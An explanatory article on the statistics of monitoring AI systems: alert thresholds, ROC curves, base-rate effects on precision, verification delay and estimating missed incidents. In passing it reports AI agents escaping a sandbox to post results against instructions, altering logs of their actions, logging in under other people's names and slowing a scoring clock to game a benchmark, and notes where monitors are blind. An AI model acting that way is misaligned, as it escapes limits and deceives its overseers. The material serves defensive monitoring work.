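# Base rates and verification delay in monitoring AI systems for dangerous activity

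## What AI monitors watch and how an alert is raised

Companies that build or operate AI systems also run monitors, which are software that examines the systems' activity and raises an alert when some of it may be an incident. An incident could be a user trying to break into a network with a chatbot's help, or an AI agent using access that nobody gave it. (An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by itself, with tools such as a command line or a web browser.) An alert means only that something needs checking. Checking takes time, nearly all activity is harmless, and a real incident can be over before a reviewer has finished reading the evidence. The rarity of incidents, the monitor's error rates and the speed of the checks therefore have to be considered together.

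### Watching users and watching agents

Misuse monitoring looks for people who use an AI system to cause harm. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disrupted a series of misuse operations between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several operations by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it. The attackers used Claude to scan for weak targets, break into them and take them over. In one intrusion, they started with a single stolen developer token, a digital key to a software account, and gained full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

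Agent monitoring watches what the AI system itself does, even when its task is harmless. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a mild example. OpenAI told a model built for long unsupervised work to improve the training recipe for a small language model and to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The task was part of a public project whose rules were to post results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model followed those rules instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted its results on GitHub.

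The two kinds of monitoring need different reviewers. OpenAI has since added a monitor that can pause a long session and ask the user to review it. If the alarm is false, the user lets the work continue. In a misuse case, the user is the suspect, so company staff have to review the alert instead.

Both also need a rule that defines what is allowed. Chetan Arora, a software and cybersecurity academic at Monash University, told The Indian Express that monitoring is only as good as the boundary it checks against, and that many organisations deploy agents without writing down what the agents may do. The GitHub case is clear only because someone had specified Slack in writing.

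### What a monitor can read

The most obvious thing to monitor is the conversation. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, on users' requests and Claude's responses, sometimes before delivery and sometimes after. Checking before delivery makes it possible to block a harmful answer instead of only investigating it afterward. A classifier that reads answers without the questions can miss harmful ones, because attackers in Anthropic's tests got the model to disguise its answers so that they looked harmless by themselves. When Anthropic replaced separate input and output classifiers with one that reads each answer together with its question, successful attacks by human testers fell by more than half, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The change required 50% more computing, which the company then had to offset by other means.

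When monitoring an agent, a monitor can also read its tool calls, which include the commands it runs, the files it opens and the requests it sends. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has described a monitor that reviews each proposed action before it happens and holds suspicious ones for a human to review. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compared monitors with and without access to this reasoning. Access helped when an agent revealed a hidden side task in its reasoning but left no trace of it in its tool calls. The paper still used actions alone as its main setting, because the reasoning may be unavailable or may misrepresent what drives the agent.

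A monitor can read a model's internal activations as well as its text. Activations are the numbers the model's network computes while it processes each word. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input, and because the model has already computed them, running a probe takes almost no extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team's best probes roughly matched large language-model classifiers at spotting requests for help with cyberattacks, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has put such probes into its Gemini models. Probes are weaker on unfamiliar input. Those trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the team changed the design.

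Network logs record which machines an agent contacted and when. They are better evidence when a separate machine keeps them out of the agent's reach, because an agent may try to alter logs it can write to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Indian Express reported that investigators found roughly a fifth of those agents had tried to alter the logs of their actions.

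A monitor can also miss dangerous activity if it reads too little at once. OpenAI found that each step of a long run can look acceptable even when the full sequence is something nobody would have approved, and its monitor now reads the whole run. Reading one agent's whole run can still be too little. Arora pointed out that the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face breach did not look suspicious individually.

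### From a score to an alert

Some monitors output a yes or no. Many instead output a suspicion score, for example between 0 and 1, and the operator sets a threshold. Any activity that scores above the threshold triggers an alert or an automatic response, such as a refusal.

The choice of threshold matters because incidents and harmless activity have overlapping scores. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks as their test case partly for this reason, since a criminal's request can look very much like one from a security engineer testing her own employer's defences. Any threshold will therefore misclassify some activity. Each monitored unit is either an incident or harmless, and is either flagged or not, which gives four possible outcomes.

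| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| **True incident** | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN), a miss |
| **Harmless activity** | False positive (FP), a false alarm | True negative (TN) |

Three rates follow from the counts in these cells:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of true incidents that the monitor flags.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless units that it flags.
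- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alerts that are true incidents.

A false-positive rate of 0.1% means that the monitor flags one harmless unit in a thousand. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false, which can be more than half even at 0.1% when incidents are rare enough.

The counts also depend on how "incident" is defined. OpenAI replayed earlier cases of misconduct with its new safeguards switched on and judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model noticed that a resource was gone and, without good reason, began logging in to other live machines under its owner's name, then tried and failed to log in under other employees' names. If the definition includes this case, the miss is a false negative and lowers recall; otherwise it is a true negative and recall is unchanged.

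A company may count messages, sessions, accounts or whole runs, and the false-positive rate for one of these units is a poor guide to the rate for another. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows how false alarms accumulate over a task. If a harmless task contains *n* independent checks, each with false-positive rate *p*, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With ten checks per task and a 5% rate per check, that probability is about 40%. If the checks are not independent, it can lie anywhere between *p* and the smaller of *n* times *p* and 100%.

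### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more incidents but also flags more harmless activity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this tradeoff by plotting recall on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for every possible threshold. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that nothing triggers an alert, and ends at the top right, where everything does. A monitor that guesses at random traces the diagonal, and a better monitor has a curve that bends further towards the top left corner. Changing the threshold only selects a different point on the same curve, so improving the curve requires a better monitor.

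To illustrate the trade-offs, suppose a very good monitor's scores for harmless sessions follow a bell curve, and its scores for incidents follow another of the same width, centred 4.37 standard deviations higher.

| Threshold (standard deviations above the harmless average) | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 98% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 74% |
| 4.26 | 0.001% | 54% |

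The first tenfold cut in false alarms lowers recall by 8 percentage points, the second by another 16 and the third by another 20. Operators who need very few false alarms are therefore in the range where each further cut loses the most recall.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen incident scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless unit, with ties counting half. The monitor in the table has an AUROC of about 0.999. AUROC is useful for comparing designs but poorly predicts how a monitor will perform for an operator, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Gao tested activation monitors on several benchmarks and fixed each threshold in advance. On one benchmark, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 caught 64% of the bad cases at the threshold intended to give 5% false alarms. On another benchmark,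 a monitor with a lower AUROC, 0.935, caught 72%.

Gao's starkest result comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in a tool's output tries to hijack an agent. A monitor with an area under the curve of 0.92 caught none of the 38 cases at its 5% setting. Gao labels this test insufficiently supported because it fell short of the 40 positive cases required beforehand. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, since the area refers to single attempts and the 5% refers to tasks of ten attempts each. Still, a monitor can rank examples well and be useless because it catches nothing at the setting its operator can use, and the operator can't tell this from the area alone.

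Someone has to choose the threshold at which the monitor raises an alert. Gao describes setting a limit on false alarms and choosing the threshold with the highest recall within that limit. Kramár and colleagues instead minimised a weighted sum of missed detections and false alarms, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

### The time line of an incident

None of these rates contains a clock. A monitor with perfect recall is no help if its alerts arrive after the data has gone. Five moments matter, and in the simplest case they come in this order:

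```
start          first alert        confirmation     response     irreversible harm
  |-----------------|-------------------|--------------|----------------|
  |<-- detection -->|<- verification -->|
  |      delay      |       delay       |
  |<-------------------------- time to harm --------------------------->|
```

Detection delay runs from the start of the incident to the first alert. Verification delay runs from that alert to a justified decision that it is true or false, and it includes the hours in which the alert sits in a queue. Time to harm runs from the start to the point at which nobody can prevent the damage any more. If the company waits for confirmation before it acts, it succeeds only when

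detection delay + verification delay + response time < time to harm.

The takeover in Anthropic's report took three hours, so if the harm is full control of the victim's cloud, the time to harm is 180 minutes. Suppose, using invented figures for the rest, that the first alert comes after 40 minutes, an analyst needs 90 minutes to confirm it, and cutting off the account takes 10. The account is then cut off at minute 140, 40 minutes before the harm. If the same alert first waits two hours for an analyst to become free, the account is cut off at minute 260, 80 minutes after the harm, even though the monitor performed equally well.

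Confirming an alert can take a lot of work. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes detection, then an investigation of what the actor did and how, then attribution where the evidence allows, and finally a ban on the accounts. Leads can come from staff, partner organisations and public sources as well as from monitors.

Harm can become irreversible sooner than it seems. OpenAI quickly closed the submission its model had posted to GitHub, but several project participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. Several later record submissions cite it. The damage was slight, but closing the submission could not undo it.

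The order of events can also change. OpenAI's monitor for long runs pauses the session first, so the response comes before confirmation. A monitor that checks each action before it happens can raise an alert before any harm begins. A missed incident goes from start to harm without an alert.

### A running example

The calculations that follow all use the same numbers. A company's agents run 1,000,000 sessions a day, and ten of those sessions are true incidents. The base rate, which is the share of monitored units that are true incidents, is therefore 1 in 100,000, or 0.001%. The monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, both per session, as in the second row of the threshold table above.

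The example's numbers are round, but its false-alarm rate of 0.1% per session is not unrealistically high. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with weapons, raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. Anthropic reported that their successor refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of live traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. That rate is per query, while the example's is per session. For a session of 20 queries, Gao's bounds give a chance of between 0.05% and 1% of at least one false alarm, so 0.1% per session may already be a demanding standard.

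The figure of ten incidents a day is an assumption. For comparison, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, a little over two a day. That count excludes anyone who was never caught.

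## Base rates and the share of alerts that are true

On an average day in the running example, the monitor catches nine of the ten incidents. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless sessions, or 1,000 false alerts. Only nine of the 1,009 alerts are true, so precision is about 0.9%, even though the monitor classifies 90% of incidents and 99.9% of harmless sessions correctly.

Most people would guess a much higher figure because they consider the monitor's accuracy but forget how rare incidents are. Psychologists call this mistake the base-rate fallacy.

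### Bayes' theorem applied to alerts

Bayes' theorem turns this count into a general rule. Let I mean that a session is an incident and A that the monitor raises an alert about it. P(A | I) is the probability of an alert given an incident, which is recall, and P(I | A) is the probability of an incident given an alert, which is precision. The share of all sessions that are both incidents and flagged equals P(I) × P(A | I). It also equals P(A) × P(I | A). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(A) gives the theorem:

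P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / P(A)

Alerts come from incidents and from harmless sessions, so P(A) is the sum of the two:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

With the example's numbers, this is 0.000009 / (0.000009 + 0.00099999), or 0.9% again.

The same rule is simpler in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

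odds after the alert = odds before the alert × (recall / false-positive rate)

The last term is the likelihood ratio of an alert, or how many times more probable an alert is if there is an incident than if there is none. Here it is 0.9 / 0.001 = 900. The odds of an incident start at 1 to 99,999, and the alert raises them to 900 to 99,999, or about 1 to 111. The alert is strong evidence, but an incident remains unlikely because the initial odds were so low.

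The same monitor would look excellent if incidents were more common:

| Base rate | True alerts per million sessions | False alerts per million sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

At low base rates, better recall hardly improves precision. A monitor that caught all ten incidents would have a precision of only 1.0%, while halving the false-positive rate would nearly double precision, to 1.8%. For half the alerts to be true, the monitor could raise only nine false alerts a day. That requires a false-positive rate of about 9 in a million, roughly a hundredth of the current one, with no loss of recall.

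Raising the threshold lowers recall. For the bell-curve monitor in the threshold table, a false-positive rate of 0.001% gives ten false alerts a day and 5.4 true ones, so precision is 35%. Raising the threshold enough to reach 50% precision would make the monitor miss slightly more than half of all incidents.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

The same problem arose earlier with software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies Bayes' theorem to a hypothetical small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. The site's computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. There are two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in 1,000,000 records. One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the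 alarms.

If an intrusion detector catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are true. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, the share falls only to 58%. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, however, about 2% of alarms are true even if the detector catches every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited much more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks.

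Axelsson's conclusion also depends on how many false alarms the officer will tolerate. At a precision of 2%, his site has about 100 false alarms a day, and he accepted that one person could in theory investigate them all. But he expected the officer to stop taking alarms seriously long before that, and he set the limit at about half of all alarms being false. He had no computer security experiments to support this figure. He based it on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested to him that even 50% was generous.

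Axelsson then compared his requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. Those that looked for unusual behaviour did worst, while some that looked for known attack patterns came close to meeting the requirement. He did not claim to have shown that the requirement was unattainable, and wrote that more work was needed before anyone could prove that.

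Two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) repeated the exercise for a large network with a documented inbound flow of 2.5 terabytes a day. That is about 120 million packets an hour, where a packet is a small chunk of network data, here about 870 bytes. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets would produce about 442,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst checks 12 alarms an hour, checking them all would take about 37,000 analysts working at once.

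This figure depends heavily on counting every packet as a separate case. Erbacher notes that counting sessions is less problematic and that software could remove repeated alerts before anyone sees them. He also cites a survey by the security company FireEye in which 37% of large enterprises reported more than 10,000 alerts a month, or about 14 an hour. Respondents said 52% of these were false and 64% were redundant. Erbacher takes the gap between 14 and 442,000 as proof that research detectors are unusable. It also means that the systems companies use in practice produce few enough alerts for people to handle.

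Erbacher found researchers using "false alarm rate" for three different measures: the share of harmless cases flagged (0.1% in the running example), the share of alerts that are false (99.1%) and the share of attacks missed (10%). He also rejects accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector classifies correctly, as a measure. In the running example, a program that never raised an alert would be 99.999% accurate, higher than the monitor's 99.9%.

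*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (Stamp, 2022) describes a detector trained to recognise attackers' misuse of programs that come with Windows. In testing, its average precision was 99.8% and its average recall 99.0%. In a simulation, it caught all 83 malicious commands, though some of these came from its training data. Microsoft's built-in antivirus caught eight. When Stamp ran the detector on live commands from many client machines, it produced far more false positives than he expected. He attributed this to the base rate and advised filtering such a detector's alerts before they reach analysts, for example with a list of commands known to be safe.

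### Test sets full of attacks

Researchers usually test monitors for AI agents on a far higher share of attacks than an operator would see. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read records of an agent's behaviour. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied that share. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) provides an example of how the share affects precision. Its detector looks for failed agent runs, and 87% of the runs in its test pool were failures, so precision was at least 97%. At the paper's main setting, which gives 63% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, precision would be 25% if one run in twenty failed and 6% if one in a hundred did.

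Abbasi and colleagues also tested detectors of their own. One had an AUROC of 0.879, caught 77% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise about 12 false alerts for each true one, a precision of 7.6%. If only 0.1% were hijacked, precision would be 0.4%. Precision also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of a harmless group that was hard to tell from attacks. At the 2% attack rate, precision would therefore be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were from the difficult group.

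One detector in the study, which used only the words in each record, learned to recognize how the researchers had generated their data. The word "2026", for instance, appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless records it trained on but in only 5% of the attacked ones. The detector flagged none of the 825 harmless cases and caught 76% of the attacks, but on a different benchmark it did no better than guessing.

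*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI models can predict that a series of harmless-looking steps will end in an unethical one. Its precision figures assume a base rate of 8%, roughly the share of malicious queries in some collections of real user traffic. The paper acknowledges that this is only a stand-in for how often agents misbehave. Even at 8%, more than half of the alerts from a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate would be false. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, had a precision of 100% but missed 31% of the unethical cases. The benchmark has at most 1,000 pairs of cases, too few to tell whether a monitor's false-positive rate is zero or several in a million. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, several false positives per million cases would make up a substantial share of the alerts.

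### Messages, sessions or accounts

The same traffic can have different base rates depending on whether the operator counts messages, sessions or accounts. Suppose each session in the running example contains 20 messages, each incident involves two harmful messages, each account runs ten sessions a day, and every incident comes from a different account.

| Unit | Units a day | Units that are incidents | Base rate | False-positive rate for 50% precision at 90% recall |
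|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 20,000,000 | 20 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9 in a million |
| Session | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 9 in a million |
| Account | 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 90 in a million |

The operator can tolerate a similar number of false alerts a day in every row, 18 in the first and nine in each of the others, even though the requirement looks a hundred times easier for accounts than for messages. A monitor that reviews whole accounts can combine more evidence about each one, but it also sees more harmless activity that may look odd. If a single attacker were behind all ten incidents, the base rate for accounts would fall to 1 in 100,000, the same as for sessions.

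Counting events instead of records did not change Axelsson's base rate. He grouped his records into events of ten, which turned 20 suspicious records in a million into two suspicious events in 100,000. The rate stayed the same only because he gave intrusions and harmless events the same length. He acknowledged that someone using a stolen identity might leave traces in many more records, and he called for different units for different kinds of intrusion.

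How fast false alerts add up over a session also depends on how much they cluster. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports on a probe that flags calls in which an AI agent leaks information. With a nominal 5% chance of a flag on each call, about 69% of episodes would contain at least one flag if the flags were independent. The actual figure was 59%, because some episodes had several flags. The rate per call determines the workload if a reviewer checks every flag, but the rate per episode matters more if a flag stops the agent. The paper recommends a separate threshold for stopping the agent.

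Operators can avoid much of this confusion by reporting the numbers of false alerts and true incidents per day. Axelsson similarly recommended judging false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to detect.

### Many weak indicators

Requiring many small signs of danger to coincide can reduce false alerts less than expected, as *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows. The paper considers a system that checks each person for 1,000 indicators, such as having visited a particular place. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. The chance of matching 15 indicators chosen in advance is 0.005¹⁵, or about 3 in 10³⁵.

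A system that flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000 indicators is very different, because there are about 7 × 10³² ways to choose the 15. An innocent person matches five indicators on average. The number of matches approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare, independent events, so the chance of 15 or more matches is 0.0226%. In a city of a million innocent people, the system would flag about 226. If the city also contained ten real targets and the system found nine, about 4% of its alerts would be true.

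Collecting more data produces more false alerts if the threshold stays the same. With 2,000 indicators, an innocent person matches ten on average, and the chance of reaching 15 rises to about 8%. The city then has more than 80,000 false alerts instead of 226. Longer agent runs cause the same problem for an AI monitor that adds up minor oddities over a run.

Pollanen's formula for precision is *rs* / (*rs* + *nq*), where *r* is the number of real targets, *s* the recall, *n* the number of innocent people and *q* the chance of flagging each one. Precision falls towards zero if *n* grows while *r* stays fixed, but stays the same if *r* grows in proportion to *n*. Doubling an AI company's users would therefore not lower its monitor's precision if the number of attackers also doubled.

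The formula also explains why a DNA match can be convincing even after a search through a large database. The chance that two unrelated people match on a full profile is around one in a trillion, so searching a database of a million innocent people would produce a false match about once in a million searches. The likelihood ratio is large enough to outweigh the low base rate.

Pollanen goes too far when he says that, beyond a certain scale, adjusting the threshold cannot prevent failure. In his own model, with 1,000 indicators, raising the threshold from 15 matches to 20 cuts the number of false alerts from 226 to less than one. The higher threshold also misses more real targets, but he doesn't calculate how many because that depends on how many indicators real targets match. His argument about correlation is stronger. An innocent person who matches one indicator is often more likely to match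 others, since somebody who visits one flagged place may live near several more. High match counts are then more common than the model predicts, so raising the threshold removes fewer false alerts. He uses rough approximations for this part, and he had no data from working surveillance systems to test any of his analysis.

### When low precision is the right choice

A monitor with low precision can still be useful. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) describes a measure of intrusion detectors, due to Gu and colleagues, that accounts for the base rate. It is the fraction by which a detector's output reduces the uncertainty about which cases are intrusions. The running example's monitor would reduce that uncertainty by about 47%, despite a precision below 1%. It narrows the search from a million sessions to about a thousand, which include nine of the ten incidents.

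Whether those thousand alerts are worth checking depends on what mistakes cost. The survey also covers a cost-based approach that Gaffney and Ulvila proposed in 2001, and the basic rule takes only a few steps to derive. Let *p* be the probability that a session is an incident, given everything the monitor has seen. Raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × the cost of a miss. An alert is worthwhile when the second is larger, which means when

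*p* / (1 − *p*) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss.

The left-hand side is the odds of an incident. By Bayes' theorem, these equal the likelihood ratio of the evidence multiplied by base rate / (1 − base rate). The monitor should therefore flag a session when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the first term on the right is 99,999. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a session is worth checking once the likelihood ratio of the evidence reaches about 10, even though the chance of an incident is then only about 1 in 10,000. If a miss is only 100 times as bad, the required ratio is about 1,000.

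The next table applies the 10,000-to-1 cost ratio to the bell-curve monitor, with costs measured in false alarms.

| Threshold (standard deviations) | False alerts a day | Incidents caught, of 10 | Precision | Total cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 10,000 | 9.8 | 0.1% | 12,000 |
| 2.71 | 3,400 | 9.5 | 0.3% | 8,200 |
| 3.09 | 1,000 | 9.0 | 0.9% | 11,000 |
| 3.72 | 100 | 7.4 | 7% | 26,000 |
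| 4.43 | 5 | 4.8 | 50% | 52,000 |

The threshold with the lowest cost is 2.71, where a borderline session has a likelihood ratio of 10. Its precision is 0.3%, lower than in the running example. If an operator required 50% precision, the cost would be more than six times as high, and nearly all of it would come from missed incidents.

The rule depends on how we measure the losses from misses and false alarms. The loss from a miss should include only the damage that a timely alert could have prevented. The loss from a false alarm depends on the response. Wrongly banning a customer does far more harm than taking a few minutes of a reviewer's time, so it calls for much stronger evidence.

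The rule also assumes that the thousandth false alarm does no more harm than the first. This is false when reviewers are fully occupied, because each extra alert then delays all those behind it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) observes that in practice operators decide how many false positives to accept based on their review capacity, not a precision target. Acting on every alert and ignoring them all are both poor policies. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers intermediate ones, which it calls waiting-time policies.

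### Does rarity make monitoring impractical?

The results so far suggest a general argument against monitoring AI systems for rare dangers. Incidents are rare, and false-positive rates cannot fall far enough to make up for this. Since people must check every alert, reviewers will spend nearly all their time on false alarms, and no company will be able or willing to pay for that.

The best-supported claim is that serious incidents are rare. OpenAI ran a monitor over its internal coding agents for five months, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that none of the tens of millions of agent runs triggered the highest severity level, which the company reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. These figures don't establish the true base rate, because nobody knows what the monitor missed.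 It flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but employees may overlook the same incidents the monitor does.

Incidents may be concentrated in certain kinds of session. Suppose that 1% of the sessions in the running example involve tools that could do serious damage, and that eight of the ten incidents occur there. The base rate in this group is then 8 in 10,000. A monitor that covered only these sessions, with the same error rates, would raise about seven true alerts and ten false ones, for a precision of 42%. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because harmless sessions of this kind look more like incidents, as they did for Abbasi and colleagues' detector. If the false-positive rate among them were ten times as high, precision would be 7%. The two incidents elsewhere would also go unmonitored unless the company kept a second monitor for them.

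The evidence on false-positive rates is mixed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on Anthropic's newer classifiers, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% per query on live traffic during the first week after release. Live traffic is a better guide than a test set, and nearly all refusals in ordinary traffic are false positives because harmful requests are so rare. But this rate is still about 55 times the 9 in a million per session needed for 50% precision in the running example. Some monitors also have a minimum false-positive rate that no threshold can reduce. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that if a monitor gives its highest possible score to 1% of harmless runs, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least that 1%.

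OpenAI's internal monitor did much better. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million runs, its 1,000 alerts, including the true ones, amount to at most 50 per million runs. That is at most about six times the 9 in a million. The comparison favors the monitor, because its recall is unknown and employees' coding agents probably behave more predictably than the public does. Still, such rates seem achievable.

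"Far enough" is also based on the assumption that about half of all alerts should be true. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best setting for the bell-curve monitor has a false-positive rate of 0.34%, and Anthropic's classifiers are already below that on single queries. In that case, the argument depends on whether people can handle the alerts.

At Erbacher's rate of 12 alerts an hour, or five minutes each, reviewing the running example's 1,009 daily alerts would take 84 hours of work. That is about 11 people on eight-hour shifts, which a company running a million agent sessions a day could afford. But five minutes may only be enough to dismiss an obvious mistake. If every alert took 90 minutes, the company would need about 190 people a day, and a small firm with the same traffic could not review them all.

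But people do not have to check every alert in full. Software can merge duplicates and discard known safe activity, as Erbacher and Stamp suggest. A slower, more accurate monitor can then examine what is left before a person does. When the worry is an agent's behaviour rather than its user's, the user can do some of the checking. Each of these shortcuts can also miss real incidents. A company that reviewed a random tenth of its alerts would need only one or two people working at Erbacher's rate, but they would see about one of each day's ten incidents.

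## Measuring error rates when incidents are rare

The running example treats the base rate and the monitor's recall as known. A real company has to estimate both, and it can estimate only their product from its alerts alone. After checking all 1,009 alerts from one day, the company knows that nine were true but doesn't know about the tenth incident, because nobody had a reason to look at that session. Nine true alerts a day could mean ten incidents and a recall of 90%, or 90 incidents and a recall of 10%.

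The false-positive rate is much easier to estimate. Nearly all sessions are harmless, so the company can divide its 1,000 false alerts by a million sessions and get 0.1%. The answer is practically the same whether the day had 10 incidents or 90.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers have the same problem with screening tests. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, which settles the diagnosis, only if a man's PSA is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so little is known about how many men below the threshold have cancer. Verification bias is the error from estimating a test's accuracy mainly from the cases the test itself selected for checking.

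According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, the bias makes recall look too high and makes a test look worse than it is at clearing healthy people. In the running example, every checked session had triggered an alert, whether it was harmless or an incident, so recall and the false-positive rate both appear to be 100%. The company can correct the false-positive rate by counting all its sessions, but it has no count that would correct recall.

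Researchers often overlook this bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Reid, Lachs and Feinstein that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

Checking everyone doesn't remove the bias if the checks differ. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Only 57 had the definitive X-ray examination. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of any sign of a clot during follow-up. An AI company makes a similar compromise if it investigates every alert for an hour but assumes every other session is harmless unless somebody complains.

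### Checking a sample of unflagged activity

The company can estimate how many cases it misses by checking a random sample of the sessions its monitor did not flag. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a similar medical correction by Begg and Greenes, which takes the share of true cases among people whom doctors checked and applies it to similar people whom they did not. With a 5% random sample, each miss that reviewers find represents about 20 misses in total.

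The monitor leaves 998,991 sessions a day unflagged, so a 5% sample contains about 50,000. One of these unflagged sessions each day is an incident, and it has a 5% chance of being in the sample. The company will therefore find about one miss every 20 days on average, and in more than a third of 20-day periods it will find none.

After 100 days, reviewers would expect to have found five misses, representing about 100 in all. The monitor would have caught 900 incidents over the same period, which gives the correct recall of 90%. But the 95% confidence interval for a count of five runs from 1.6 to 11.7, so recall could be anywhere from 79% to 97%. The simulation study that used the PSA example found medical corrections inadequate because there may be too few false negatives to work with.

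Checking the 50,000 sampled sessions at five minutes each would also occupy about 520 people a day, compared with 11 for the alerts. An AI model would therefore have to do most of the reading, which brings back the base-rate problem. If the model wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless sessions as incidents, it will report 50 misses a day, when the sample contains only one every 20 days. Multiplying those reports by 20 would give an estimate of 1,000 misses a day and a recall of 0.9%. People therefore have to confirm each suspected miss before it enters the estimate. They also need some evidence that the model can recognise incidents the monitor misses, since similar models may overlook the same ones.

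*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) describes ways to get more from a limited number of checks, such as sampling more heavily where errors are likely. For the bell-curve monitor, about 9,000 unflagged sessions a day score between 2.33 and the threshold of 3.09, and they contain about 80% of the missed incidents. Checking all of them would take less than a fifth of the work of checking the 5% sample and would find about four missed incidents every five days.

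Such a sample is no longer representative, so the company has to weight its results. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) did this for a model that detects mentions of pregnancy in police reports of car crashes. The validation sample concentrated on reports with a predicted probability between 0.30 and 0.95, and included only 100 reports from above that range and 25 from below it. The paper weighted each report by the inverse of its chance of selection, so the extra checks in the middle range made the estimate more precise without biasing it.

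The weights can become a problem if the scores are poor. If the company checks one in a thousand low-scoring sessions and finds an incident, that single case counts as a thousand. Ignoring low scores would be worse. METR (2025) gives an example in which an agent had to make a program run faster and instead slowed down the clock that the scoring program used. An AI monitor scored the run 0 out of 10 for suspicion, so a company that checked only the cases near its threshold would never find it.

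### The rule of three

Before a monitor goes into use, its developers may want to show that it hardly ever raises false alarms. Suppose they test it on *n* harmless cases and it flags none. If the true false-positive rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

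*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

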